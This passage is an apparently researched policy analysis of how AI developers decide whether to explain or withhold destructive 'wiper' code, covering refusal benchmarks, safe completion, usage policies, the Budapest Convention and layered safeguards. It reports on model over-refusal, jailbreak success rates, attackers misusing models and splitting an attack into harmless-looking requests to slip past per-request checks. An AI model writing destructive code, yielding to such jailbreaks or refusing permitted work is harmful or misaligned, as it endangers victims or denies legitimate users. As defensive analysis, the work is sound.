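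Artex also shows how hard it is to withdraw a published tool. The FBI issued a technical warning about it on 13 November 2026, and its developer has removed the original copy. According to Arete, a security company, attackers can still get archived and modified versions, and about 4,100 internet addresses may be hosting it. Artex finds and exploits weaknesses and needs a model to run it, but a published model would be just as hard to recall.

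However, criminals go to considerable trouble to use the models that companies control, which suggests that freely available models are not as good. Anthropic describes a black market in stolen access to Claude. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never did. Stolen access also provides free computing power and makes the activity look like somebody else's, but those benefits explain the general trade in stolen access better than they explain the pursuit of one unreleased model.

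That reply is much weaker for wipers. The best models may have an important advantage in finding unknown weaknesses or running a long intrusion, but writing a basic wiper does not require them. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. If people can run damaging campaigns with lesser models, open-weight models can become good enough to write simple destructive code without matching the best models.

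Refusing also has a drawback when it sends people elsewhere. In a 2025 case that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, an attacker used its models to speed up malware development, which gave the company a chance to spot and disrupt the operation in what looked like its early stages. OpenAI would not have seen this activity if the attacker had used a private model. This is hardly a reason to write wipers for people, since the company can investigate an account whether or not the model answers. But when a user goes silent after a refusal, the refusal may not have succeeded, because the user may have continued elsewhere.

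The part of the fourth premise that remains is the claim that a refusal makes some people give up. Setting up an open-weight model takes some skill and patience, and a person who asks for a wiper in a fit of anger may have neither. A refusal would barely hinder the group behind the Polish attacks. Some would-be saboteurs plausibly do give up, but threat reports can't be used to count them, because they leave no attack to investigate.

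## Explaining destructive code versus supplying it

A model that refused every question about wipers might deter a few would-be saboteurs, but it would also turn away students, reporters and the people who clean up after attacks. Most of them want to understand destructive code and don't need a working copy. Developers can let a model answer these people's questions and still withhold the code, provided they can distinguish explaining destructive code from supplying it.

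Chat models should withhold operational capability, meaning something a person could use to cause the harm with little further work, such as a finished wiper. An educational simplification deliberately leaves out whatever a person would need to do the thing it describes. For example, a diagram might show a wiper arriving on a network, ruining the files and leaving the computers unable to start. Learners lose very little from the omission, because nobody needs working code to understand why a company should keep backups offline. Length and tone are poor guides to whether an answer is operational, since a few lines of code with friendly comments could empty a database, while a forty-page history of NotPetya may contain nothing an attacker can use.

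### Four tests for the line

Whether the output runs is the easiest test to apply, but it doesn't reliably separate explaining destructive code from supplying it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code requests, describes one benchmark, RedCode, that runs coding agents' output in a sealed environment. This lets researchers distinguish an agent that refused from one that tried and failed. But code that fails may take only a minute to fix. The syntax error that stopped the malicious code in Amazon Q was the sort of mistake programmers routinely correct. Exact written instructions don't run either, yet a coding agent may be able to turn them into software for somebody who can't program. Plenty of code that does run is harmless, such as an animation of a wiper spreading across a map.

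Completeness is a similarly unreliable test. A user who has already written most of a wiper needs only the missing part, and an answer that supplies it may look like a harmless fragment. Models seem prone to misjudging such requests. In a 2024 benchmark that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* covers, eleven models declined 40% of requests to write malicious code from a description but only 12% of requests that included code to work on. Complete code can also be legitimate, such as the software a hospital uses to erase old disks.

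A wiper can do damage without a named target, as the spread of NotPetya showed, and legitimate maintenance usually concerns particular machines. A technician wiping fifty retired computers, for example, could name all of them. Still, a request that names a victim looks worse than one that doesn't, and code adapted to one company's systems saves an attacker work.

The fourth test is how much work remains for the user. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) calls this "offensive action contribution" and grades it on four levels, from almost none to near-full automation. The grade depends on the remaining workload rather than the number of steps, since one step may be harder than ten others. On this scale, a finished wiper would presumably make a "meaningful" contribution for most attackers, who would still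 have to get into a network. For an insider with a working password, it would come close to full automation.

This is the best of the four tests, because the other three are mostly evidence about it. Code that runs, is complete and fits the victim leaves less to do. But this test isn't enough by itself. The same outline might leave an experienced programmer with an hour's work and a beginner unable to finish. Somebody can also split a job into requests that each contribute little, and Linder and colleagues accept that their framework can't solve this problem while it judges requests one at a time. The test also measures progress towards an act, not whether the act is harmful. Linder and colleagues therefore also ask how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

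That list deliberately omits the requester's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues had their experts ignore it, partly because three leading models had refused one request and carried out another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its opening remarks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in o3, an older OpenAI model. It gave full technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when a differently worded question asked for the same figures.

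Anyone can claim a good purpose, so the claim should count for little, but a stated intent to do harm is more informative because few people have a reason to claim it falsely. Under OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the model should decline to give even general information once a user clearly says they intend harm.

### Sorting 1,554 requests for malicious code

The most systematic attempt to separate the two kinds of request uses something close to the first test. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) object that studies of refusal mix requests for malicious software with requests for security knowledge, so a single refusal rate covers both. They took 3,133 prompts from four public collections and had five AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, label each one as a request for executable code or for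 information in ordinary language. A label was supposed to stand only if at least three models chose it. After a final quality check, the bank contained 1,554 requests for code, 105 of them labeled "system destruction".

The judges were unanimous on 69.3% of the 3,133 prompts. That figure understates their agreement, because on 645 prompts at least one judge returned an error or an unusable answer. On the 2,488 that all five managed to label, they were unanimous 87% of the time. For those prompts Young and Moody report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

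κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judges use each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so the judges achieved about 88% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Most of the disagreements came from one of the four collections, CySecBench, where agreement between the judges (kappa) fell to 0.775. Many of its prompts use verbs such as "design" and "implement", which can apply to either a program or a plan. The type of judge model also mattered slightly. On 7.6% of all prompts, the two programming models gave the same label, but it differed from the majority label of the three general-purpose models.

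In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) repeated the exercise with 6,675 prompts from eight collections. The second panel gave 94.45% of the original prompts the same label as the first. They say the two panels had no judge in common, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both lists, so four of the five judges were new. The follow-up also treats 98 of the original prompts as ambiguous, although the first paper reported none. The later count is more believable, since the first paper's own breakdown includes prompts on which only two judges agreed.

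One request that divided the second panel concerned a method for disguising what a program does. Three judges thought the user wanted a description and two thought the user wanted software. The panel could not decide on four other requests, each for a game or an app that would promote something harmful, because the judges split evenly over whether the user wanted a working product or an idea for one.

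These studies are good evidence that judges can tell a request for code from a request for prose, but much weaker evidence that this distinction matches how dangerous a request is. The labelling rules count step-by-step instructions in plain English as knowledge, however useful they would be to an attacker. Part of the agreement comes from the choice of labels. Young and Moody allowed "mixed" and "unclear" as answers in a pilot, but dropped both after agreement fell and most of the remaining disputes were over what counted as mixed. They had no human labels to compare with the judges' labels. The prompts came from collections meant to test refusal, so the judges never had to decide whether a program that erases a disk was for a hospital or a saboteur.

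### Five people who might ask

A student who asks what a wiper does needs to know its purpose and effects, how it differs from ransomware, what damage past attacks did and why backups help. None of that requires code. A design that a programmer could build from would supply destructive code rather than explain it, and so would a "minimal working example" for the appendix of an essay. The model can't check that the person is a student, and being a student doesn't rule out bad intent. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic traced attacks on roughly fifty organisations to two people it described as undergraduates. The right answer hardly depends on who is asking, because an explanation that meets a student's needs gives an attacker almost nothing to use.

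A journalist covering an attack may want to know the order of events, what the victim lost, how sure investigators are about the culprit, and what a technical report means in plain English. A model can provide all of this. Readers don't need to be able to repeat the attack, so the model goes too far if it turns a summary into a procedure or rebuilds the malware for the journalist to show on television. This limit is harder to judge when details have been published, because a model that collects facts from several reports, fills the gaps and assembles them into something that works has done part of an attacker's job, even if each fact was already public.

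The novelist is easier to help, because a scene only has to be believable. It needs details such as screens going dark across an office, a manager insisting it's a power cut, and somebody realising that the backups were connected to the same network. If the scene has to show code, invented nonsense will do. A working wiper would add nothing most readers would notice, and anyone could copy it out of the manuscript and use it.

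An analyst with a captured sample needs to know what that program destroys, whether it spreads, whether the files are recoverable and how to recognise it on other machines, so a simplified educational explanation would be useless. Since the analyst already has the malware, explaining it adds much less danger than writing it would, though a criminal who had stolen somebody else's wiper could learn from the same explanation. The model can describe the sample but should not improve it, because repairing a broken sample or adapting it to new machines would make it more dangerous.

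Anthropic makes about the same distinction, listing malware reverse engineering as benign and modifying or debugging malware as prohibited. The two are hard to separate automatically. Anthropic warns on its help pages that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models, and it directs professionals to a verification programme. OpenAI likewise recommends its vetted programme for this work, according to The Next Web.

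The last person wants a harmless demonstration, perhaps to frighten a complacent board, and asks for a small program that destroys dummy files. The same program would destroy real files just as well. A version that only picked out the files to destroy would still do part of an attacker's work. A fake warning screen or a short film would serve the purpose without touching any files. A recovery drill would be better still, because a board would learn more about wipers from watching its staff take four days to restore a payroll system from backups than from seeing some files vanish.

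### "Educational" and "simple"

Criminals can reuse a working demonstration even when it carries a warning. In August 2015 Utku Sen, a hacker based in Turkey, published the source code of Hidden Tear, a sample of file-locking software, with a notice that it was for educational use only. SecurityWeek reported the following year that criminals had ignored the notice and made their own ransomware from the code. The security company Trend Micro also found that criminals had used the published code of Hidden Tear and EDA2, another of Sen's projects, as a baseline and modified it.

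Sen had left hidden weaknesses in the code, which he expected would let him rescue victims, but this failed in at least one case. Tripwire, another security company, recounts that criminals had kept their victims' decryption keys on a free hosting service, which shut the server down after a complaint, so Sen could no longer reach the keys. The criminals then offered to help the victims if Sen removed his projects and paid them three bitcoins. He withdrew both projects. The case shows that neither the warning nor the hidden weaknesses could be relied on. It doesn't show how many attacks Sen made possible, because some of these criminals would probably have found other code if he had published nothing.

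The label "educational" describes how the author hopes readers will use the code, but it doesn't change what the code does, and anyone who copies the code can remove the label. Calling an example simple is no more reassuring, because a wiper doesn't have to keep files recoverable, so crude code may be enough. Coding errors can even make the damage worse. SecurityWeek reported that one offshoot of Hidden Tear had such faulty encryption that its victims might never recover their files.

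Restricting code to test files offers little more protection. Trend Micro described one piece of ransomware that locked files only on a computer set up for testing, and suggested it might still be under development. A demonstration that works only on dummy files may therefore be much the same as unfinished malware.

### Whether there is a line at all

A sceptic could reply that explaining destructive code and supplying it differ only in the amount of detail. If a writer starts with the statement that wipers destroy files and adds one true detail at a time, the account eventually becomes a set of instructions, though no single detail makes the difference. Two findings support this view. Young and Moody's judges had trouble with the label "mixed", and Linder and colleagues' experts had only minor disagreements about how much of an attack a request would accomplish but sometimes differed over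 how much expertise it involved.

Explaining destructive code can be hard to distinguish from supplying it in intermediate cases, but the cases at either end are clear. An account of what NotPetya did to Maersk is plainly an explanation, and a tested wiper is plainly a capability. A speed limit is useful even though driving doesn't become dangerous at one particular speed, because it settles most cases and drivers know what to expect. Similarly, under a rule that sorted only the clear cases, students, journalists and novelists could get nearly everything they need, and the model would still withhold the finished program.

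The reply is less reassuring about people who are trying to get round the rule, because they can ask for something between an explanation and a finished program, where nobody is sure what to withhold. Clear cases therefore matter most for honest users and for careless or impulsive saboteurs. In the unclear cases, a developer who can only help fully or refuse must either withhold useful explanations or give away too much.

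### Safe completion

The usual compromise is a safe completion, which gives the permissible help and leaves out the dangerous part. Yuan and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, describe three ways for a model to respond. It answers a harmless question in full. If some of the content is too risky, it gives only general, non-operational guidance. If no part of the request is safe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. The threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means that the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, a user may get a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work, but no targeted advice on stealing a car.

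During training, OpenAI scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with their product:

r = h × s

A clearly unsafe answer has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it helps nobody. The model therefore does best when it helps with the useful part of a request that it can safely meet. If someone asks for a wiper to show the board, the model would do well to offer the recovery drill.

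In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to use safe completions. Human reviewers who saw answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusing model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI was assessing its own method. Its automated grading found the safe-completion model slightly less safe than the refusing one on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, which is a concern for destructive code. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe, however.

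A more serious problem is that general answers may not be safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of matched requests and gave them to twenty models. Within each set, the task stays the same while the apparent purpose changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. Another model graded the answers. It judged 58% of general answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for answers that simply did as the user asked. The figure was 19% when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that in concrete detail.

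The comparison is imperfect because the models chose how to respond, so they may have kept their general answers for the riskiest questions. The requests also covered everything from harassment to poisons, and on the ambiguous ones the automated grader was further from the average human rating than individual people typically were. Still, the gap between 58% and 19% is large, and Uppaal and colleagues' explanation, that a general answer can still reveal a weak point or a strategy, is plausible. This gives some support to the sceptic's idea of a continuum, because an answer without code can still be dangerous. It also suggests that a model should prefer to change the task. For example, someone who asks how a wiper could cripple their company is probably better served by help checking whether the company could recover.

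Safe completion also depends on consistent behavior, which many models lack. Uppaal and colleagues worded each ambiguous request in five different ways. On average, models answered all five versions safely for only 53% of the requests, and gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers for 25%. In some failures, the model didn't detect the risk. In others, it gave unsafe detail even though, when shown the request again, it could identify that a limited answer or a refusal was called for. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, more often failed in this second way.

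## How developers' written rules classify these requests

Someone has to decide which part of an answer is dangerous before a model can leave it out. AI companies publish two kinds of rules for this. Usage policies tell customers what they may not do, and often cover malware in only a phrase or two. More detailed classifications, which guide training and automatic blocking, sort cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they are. None of these documents mentions wipers by name, so how they classify a wiper depends on how their broader terms apply to it.

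### What the usage policies ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from creating or distributing "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code", which plainly includes wipers. A separate rule prohibits helping to destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure such as power grids and medical devices. The ban on malicious code has an exception for security research, testing and tool development. To qualify, the work must be legal, and users must own or operate the system, have its owner's authorisation, or be working within an official bug-reporting programme.

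The words "own or operate" leave a small gap, because a database administrator operates an employer's database without owning it. The requirement that the work be legal mostly closes it. Sabotage also doesn't qualify as security research, even if the saboteur describes it that way.

Anthropic announced the section containing these rules in August 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that coding agents had created new risks, including malware creation and large-scale abuse. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' legal terms.

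OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Because the rule covers only another's property, people who wipe their own laptops don't break it. OpenAI's terms for vetted cybersecurity customers include a fuller Cyber Abuse Policy, which lists "malware or destructive capabilities" as a form of abuse. That phrase comes closer to naming wipers than anything in the other companies' policies.

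The Cyber Abuse Policy exempts defence, education, research, privacy protection, incident response and authorised testing. The exemption applies only if the activity does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give "actionable assistance for abuse", so calling a working wiper "educational" doesn't make it acceptable.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates malware or the disruption of other people's infrastructure and services. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. The policy is unusually open about this trade-off, but the exceptions are at Google's discretion, so users cannot know in advance whether they qualify. The explicit mention of malware appeared when Google simplified the policy's wording.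 In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google told users that it was not adding new policies or changing how it enforced them.

A policy that doesn't mention malware may still prohibit it. The version of Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* that took effect in November 2025 has no malware clause, but it bans illegal activity in general. A user who announces a plan to wipe a competitor's servers clearly breaks that rule. It is less clear whether someone who asks only for the code does, because that depends on whether the law forbids writing such code. The policy doesn't apply to Mistral's open-source models or to products that run on a customer's own infrastructure.

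SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Grok, the chat model originally developed by xAI. It prohibits hacking and destroying property, but mentions viruses and malware only when it covers attacks on the company's own service. A wiper attack would usually break the rule against hacking. It would also break the rule against destroying property if data counts as property, which the policy leaves unclear.

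The *Terms of Use* (2026) of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describe the act itself most exactly. Users may not intentionally generate malicious programs, or enter other people's computer systems without permission and delete stored information. The clause introduces these as activities that endanger DeepSeek's own services, but the terms separately ban content that provides instructions for a crime, so a user would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that the clause protects nobody else.

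Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* governs an open-weight model released in April 2025. It bans creating malicious code and doing "anything else that could disable" or impair a computer system. This wording appears in a list of ways to break the law or violate other people's rights, which suggests that it doesn't stop people from wiping their own laptops. Since Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy, the policy works mainly as a condition of the licence.

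| Developer | Rules and date | Wording closest to destructive code | Stated room for legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage Policy, 12 November 2026 | Malware, ransomware and other malicious code; destruction of critical infrastructure | Security work on systems the user owns or operates, or with authorisation |
| OpenAI | Usage policies, 20 November 2026 | Destruction of another's system or property | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |
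| OpenAI | Cyber Abuse Policy, undated | Malware or destructive capabilities | Defence, education, research and authorised testing, without actionable help for abuse |
| Google | Prohibited Use Policy, 17 December 2024 | Malware; harm to others' infrastructure or services | Educational, scientific and similar reasons, or substantial public benefit, at Google's discretion |
| Meta | Llama 4 policy, undated | Malicious code, malware and viruses; anything else that could disable a computer system | None in the malware clause |
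| SpaceXSI | Acceptable Use Policy, 14 August 2026 | Hacking; destroying property | None specific to security work |
| Mistral AI | Usage Policy, 28 November 2025 | Illegal activity in general | None specific to security work |
| DeepSeek | Terms of Use, 27 March 2026 | Generating malicious programs; deleting data on others' systems without permission | None specific to security work |

The last column matters most to professional security testers. A tester suspended by Anthropic can point to a written exception, while one suspended by SpaceXSI or DeepSeek has to argue that the rule never applied. The wording is much less useful for predicting what the models will write, since a developer can train a model to be stricter or looser than its policy.

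### Two ways of sorting dangerous requests

A security team testing its own network may ask a model for the same help as an attacker, and a one-line ban on malware does not settle how the model should respond. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detailed classifications for such cases.

In July 2026 Anthropic's help pages divided the requests the company blocked by default into two kinds, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defines prohibited use as activity that is almost always malicious and has "little to no legitimate defensive application", such as stealing data in bulk and developing ransomware. High-risk dual use covers activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools. Professionals who passed Anthropic's checks could get the block on dual use lifted, but not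 the block on prohibited use.

The July guidance does not mention destroying data. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, lists "mass destruction of data or devices" first among the activities that remain prohibited at every level of access. The list also includes denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

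Most of this list describes effects, which suits destructive code better than a list of software types would. But the word "mass" leaves it unclear whether the list covers smaller acts. Someone who wants to destroy a small competitor's only database isn't planning mass destruction, even though the competitor might go out of business. The general ban on malicious code would still apply, as would the rule on stated intent if the user explained the plan.

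OpenAI published a taxonomy with three levels in February 2026, in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex:

- Low-risk dual use is legitimate or educational security work that somebody could plausibly misuse.
- High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by agents and scanning on a large scale, but stops short of destructive or otherwise harmful behaviour.
- Harmful actions are requests or assistance that enable unauthorised, destructive or harmful acts on other people's systems. The examples include executable malware, theft of passwords and "destructive actions".

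OpenAI trained the model to comply fully with low-risk requests, give a safe completion for high-risk dual use, and refuse or steer away from harmful actions. Trusted users can get more help with high-risk dual use, but those who often seek help with harmful actions can lose access.

The main difference between the two schemes is that Anthropic's July categories depend on what people usually do with a kind of software, while OpenAI's harmful level also depends on whose system is at risk. Suppose a company's staff ask a model to write a new wiper for isolated test machines, to see whether the company's security software would stop it. If people who want new wipers are almost always malicious, the staff's authorisation doesn't matter under Anthropic's definition. But the staff could argue that their request isn't a harmful action under OpenAI's taxonomy, because the machines are their own.

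Both companies might well give them the same answer, though. A finished wiper would work just as well outside the laboratory, so OpenAI could treat it as actionable assistance for abuse under the Cyber Abuse Policy.

OpenAI's scheme also limits what authorisation allows, prohibiting dual-use activity that is malicious, unauthorised or "in excess of granted authorization". A contractor hired to test a database's defences therefore cannot rely on that permission to empty it. OpenAI accepts that experts using the same taxonomy may disagree about borderline cases. It also acknowledges a remaining risk that someone could split a complex campaign into many low-risk steps.

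### Simple code and catastrophic risk

OpenAI designed its taxonomy around severe harm from "frontier" operations, meaning sustained, coordinated campaigns that often use custom tools and aim at espionage, coercion or large-scale disruption. It contrasts these with conventional abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. The taxonomy puts destructive actions at its most serious level, although a crude wiper looks like conventional abuse.

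A short, clumsy wiper can rank above an ingenious method of finding vulnerabilities because only the dual-use levels depend on sophistication. A dual-use request moves from low-risk to high-risk if it is complex, large in scale or aimed at a well-defended target. The harmful level has no minimum level of sophistication because it depends on the effect on somebody else's system.

Assessments of catastrophic risk also serve a different purpose from usage policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks from new models, rates a model's cybersecurity capability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. That rating determines which extra safeguards the company needs, not what customers may do. The ban on malicious cyber activity covers all of OpenAI's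 products, including models far too weak to be rated High, so a request can be prohibited even if it poses no catastrophic risk.

Simple code can also form part of a sophisticated campaign. OpenAI concluded that frontier risk is best assessed across whole operations rather than single actions. In the attack on the Polish heat plant, for example, the infiltration had lasted so long that even a crude wiper might have done serious damage. A developer who withheld only technically impressive code would not withhold such a wiper.

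Because simple code is the easiest kind to get elsewhere, the argument for withholding a basic wiper has to depend less on uplift than on how little most people lose when a model refuses.

### Weighing severity against benefit

None of the published rules contains a formula for deciding what to withhold, but the categories make sense as the result of weighing four things: how severe the harm could be, how many people ask for legitimate reasons, how much the model's help adds, and what a refusal costs legitimate users. Withholding an answer does more good than harm if

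p × u × H > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of requests that come from people who would misuse the answer, and u is the chance that the answer makes the difference between an attack and no attack. H is the average damage from an attack, and c is the average harm a refusal does to a legitimate user.

As an invented example, suppose one request in 100 comes from a would-be saboteur, the model's help is decisive for one saboteur in 50, and an attack does $1 million of damage on average. The expected harm from answering each request is then 0.01 × 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $200. Withholding is worthwhile if a refusal costs legitimate users less than about $202 each on average. Someone who spends ten extra minutes looking for a commercial tool loses much less than that, but a response team that loses a day during a break-in may lose far more.

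The average damage is the hardest number to choose. If one attack in a thousand cost several billion dollars, as NotPetya did, it would add millions to the average. But the attackers who do the most damage probably need the least help, so multiplying average damage by average uplift probably overstates how much damage a refusal prevents. A developer should weigh the damage that people who need the help could do, which is probably much smaller.

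This reasoning explains why companies treat vulnerability research differently from destruction. Misuse of a newly found vulnerability can do just as much harm, but defenders need to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and refusing everyone would hinder them. Checking who the users are lets a developer reduce p without refusing everyone.

New wiper code has far fewer legitimate users. Students and journalists can manage with an explanation, and a security tester can usually prove, without destroying a server, that an attacker could have destroyed it. Refusing therefore does so little harm to legitimate users that it is justified even if the code would help an attacker only slightly.

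The case for a blanket ban is weakest for verified professionals. Once a company has checked them thoroughly, the chance of misuse should be very small, so even a modest benefit might justify giving them the code. Makers of security software need such code because old samples are a poor test of whether a product can detect a new wiper. But approved users can have their accounts or files stolen, and the developer can't recall a wiper once it leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough of their reasoning to show how they weighed these points.

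### Testing the premise on disk erasure

Anthropic defines prohibited use on the premise that some activities have almost no legitimate use. Disk erasure is a good test of whether this is true of destructive code.

The premise is false if the category is software that makes data permanently unrecoverable, since that includes legitimate erasure tools. Even a company that erases 10,000 computers before retiring them is carrying out a mass destruction of data, if the words on Anthropic's October list are read literally.

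If the category instead covers only software for destroying data without the owner's consent, the premise is true almost by definition, so it is little help to a model, which usually cannot tell whether the owner has consented.

The premise is most useful for requests that an owner would have little reason to make. A hospital wants an erasure tool to identify the right disk, ask for confirmation and leave a record for auditors. It has no use for software that hides from hospital staff or spreads to machines nobody chose. A request to erase one old disk is consistent with routine maintenance, but someone who asks for software that hides or spreads is probably planning something else, even if they claim to own every machine involved.

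The written rules mostly allow people to erase their own disks. OpenAI's usage policies apply to "another's" property, and its taxonomy counts actions as harmful only when they target other people's systems. Its Cyber Abuse Policy also exempts privacy-protective uses, a fair description of erasing patient records. Anthropic's exception fits less well, because clearing out old disks is not security research. But ordinary erasure software isn't malicious code, so it shouldn't need an exception.

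A saboteur could ask for a plain erasure tool and lie about who owns the disk. The model should usually help anyway, because vendors already sell such tools. Its help would give a saboteur almost no new capability, while a refusal would inconvenience many honest people. The model can reasonably add a confirmation step to help owners avoid erasing the wrong disk, though this won't stop anyone who intends damage.

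### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

Lawmakers faced the same problem long before chat models existed. The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001, and dozens of countries in Europe and beyond have joined. Article 6 requires them to criminalise producing, selling, obtaining for use or distributing a device, including a computer program, that is "designed or adapted primarily" for committing certain other offences in the treaty. Those offences include damaging or deleting data without right and seriously hindering a computer system, so a wiper fits the description well. Article 6 also covers possessing such a program if the person intends it to be used for one of these offences.

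A person who writes a dangerous program is liable only if they act intentionally and without right. The treaty's official explanatory report adds that they must specifically intend the program to be used for one of the listed offences. Article 6(2) excludes cases with no criminal purpose, such as the "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A security team that writes a wiper to test its own laboratory machines therefore commits no offence under the article, although a chat model might still refuse to help.

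The explanatory report also describes a dispute over dual-use programs. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought this would make the offence almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every program a criminal might use, since that would include legitimate products. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Commercial disk-erasure software falls outside the offence under this test as well as under the test of intent.

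The treaty leaves each country to pass its own laws and lets countries opt out of most of Article 6. When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it reserved the right not to apply the ban to devices designed primarily for damaging data or hindering systems, which include wipers. Using a wiper on somebody else's computer is still a crime there. French law makes it an offence even to possess such a program without a legitimate reason, such as research or computer security. Mistral's general ban on illegal activity may therefore cover more requests in France than in the United States. China has not joined the treaty.

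Article 6 gives developers little direct reason to refuse. A user who gets a model to write a wiper for use against a former employer has the necessary intent, but the developer normally doesn't, because it does not want anyone to commit the offence. A practical reason for developers to set stricter rules than the treaty's is that a model must answer within seconds or minutes, whereas a court can spend months examining messages, money and witnesses to establish intent. Withholding the code regardless of intent avoids judgements the model would often get wrong, but it will also turn away some testers whose work the treaty expressly protects.

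## How training, classifiers and account review stop a request

Developers enforce rules against destructive code through several layers of safeguards, in the model and in the systems around it, so a request that gets past one layer may still fail at another. Suppose the fired technician from the earlier example asks a chat model for a program to destroy every record on the former employer's servers. The model's training should lead it to refuse. If it complies anyway, separate classifiers should recognise the request or the answer and block it. If the technician keeps asking, the developer may review the account and close it.

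Trained refusals became much more resistant during 2026 to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. When OpenAI tested models against a fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra kept to its cybersecurity rules in 91.5% of cases, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier. The margin of error is at most about five percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

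*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for OpenAI's November models, reports that the company saw jailbreak resistance regress from the previous release and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI trains its models to refuse cybersecurity tasks that its safety policy forbids. Since GPT-5.5, it has added more training on simulated tasks in which a model has to act safely as well as answer safely. This matters for destructive code because refusing to write a wiper does little good if a coding agent will delete the files itself when told to.

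Models follow this training well in tests that are not built around jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 in OpenAI's tests on requests drawn from real use, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. But jailbreaks succeeded against the same model in about 41% of the jailbreak tests on cybersecurity. The tests differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that trained refusal works much better against someone who asks plainly than against someone who prepares. An angry technician who types a blunt request and gives up would probably be refused.

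Training a model to refuse more can also lead to over-refusal, which means declining requests that the developer's own rules allow. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding product much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also had a higher rate of over-refusal. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, scored 87.5% on the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that a general tendency to refuse may explain some of Luna's higher scores.

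The model is the only layer that can write a better answer, such as a recovery drill for a worried manager. A classifier that blocks answers can stop a wiper from reaching the technician, but it allows only full help or none, so it works best as a backstop for a model that has already tried to give a safe completion.

### A stricter boundary for some accounts

A model normally has access only to the current conversation. If the technician asked for a wiper yesterday and starts a new conversation today, the model may handle today's request without any record of yesterday's. OpenAI has found a way to give the model some benefit from what the company knows about an account.

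OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on. When it is on, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally help with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the setting is for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The company's monitors also take in more context for these users.

The stricter boundary mainly affects requests related to a wiper, since the model should refuse an open request for one under either setting. An administrator might reasonably ask a model to work out which of a company's servers hold the backups, but the same question is more worrying from an account that asked for a wiper the day before. Refusing it in that case makes it harder to assemble an attack from steps that look harmless one at a time.

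The drawback of this setting is that a researcher whom OpenAI mistakenly considers high risk would lose help with a lot of ordinary security work. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens.

### The topic classifier and the reasoning monitor

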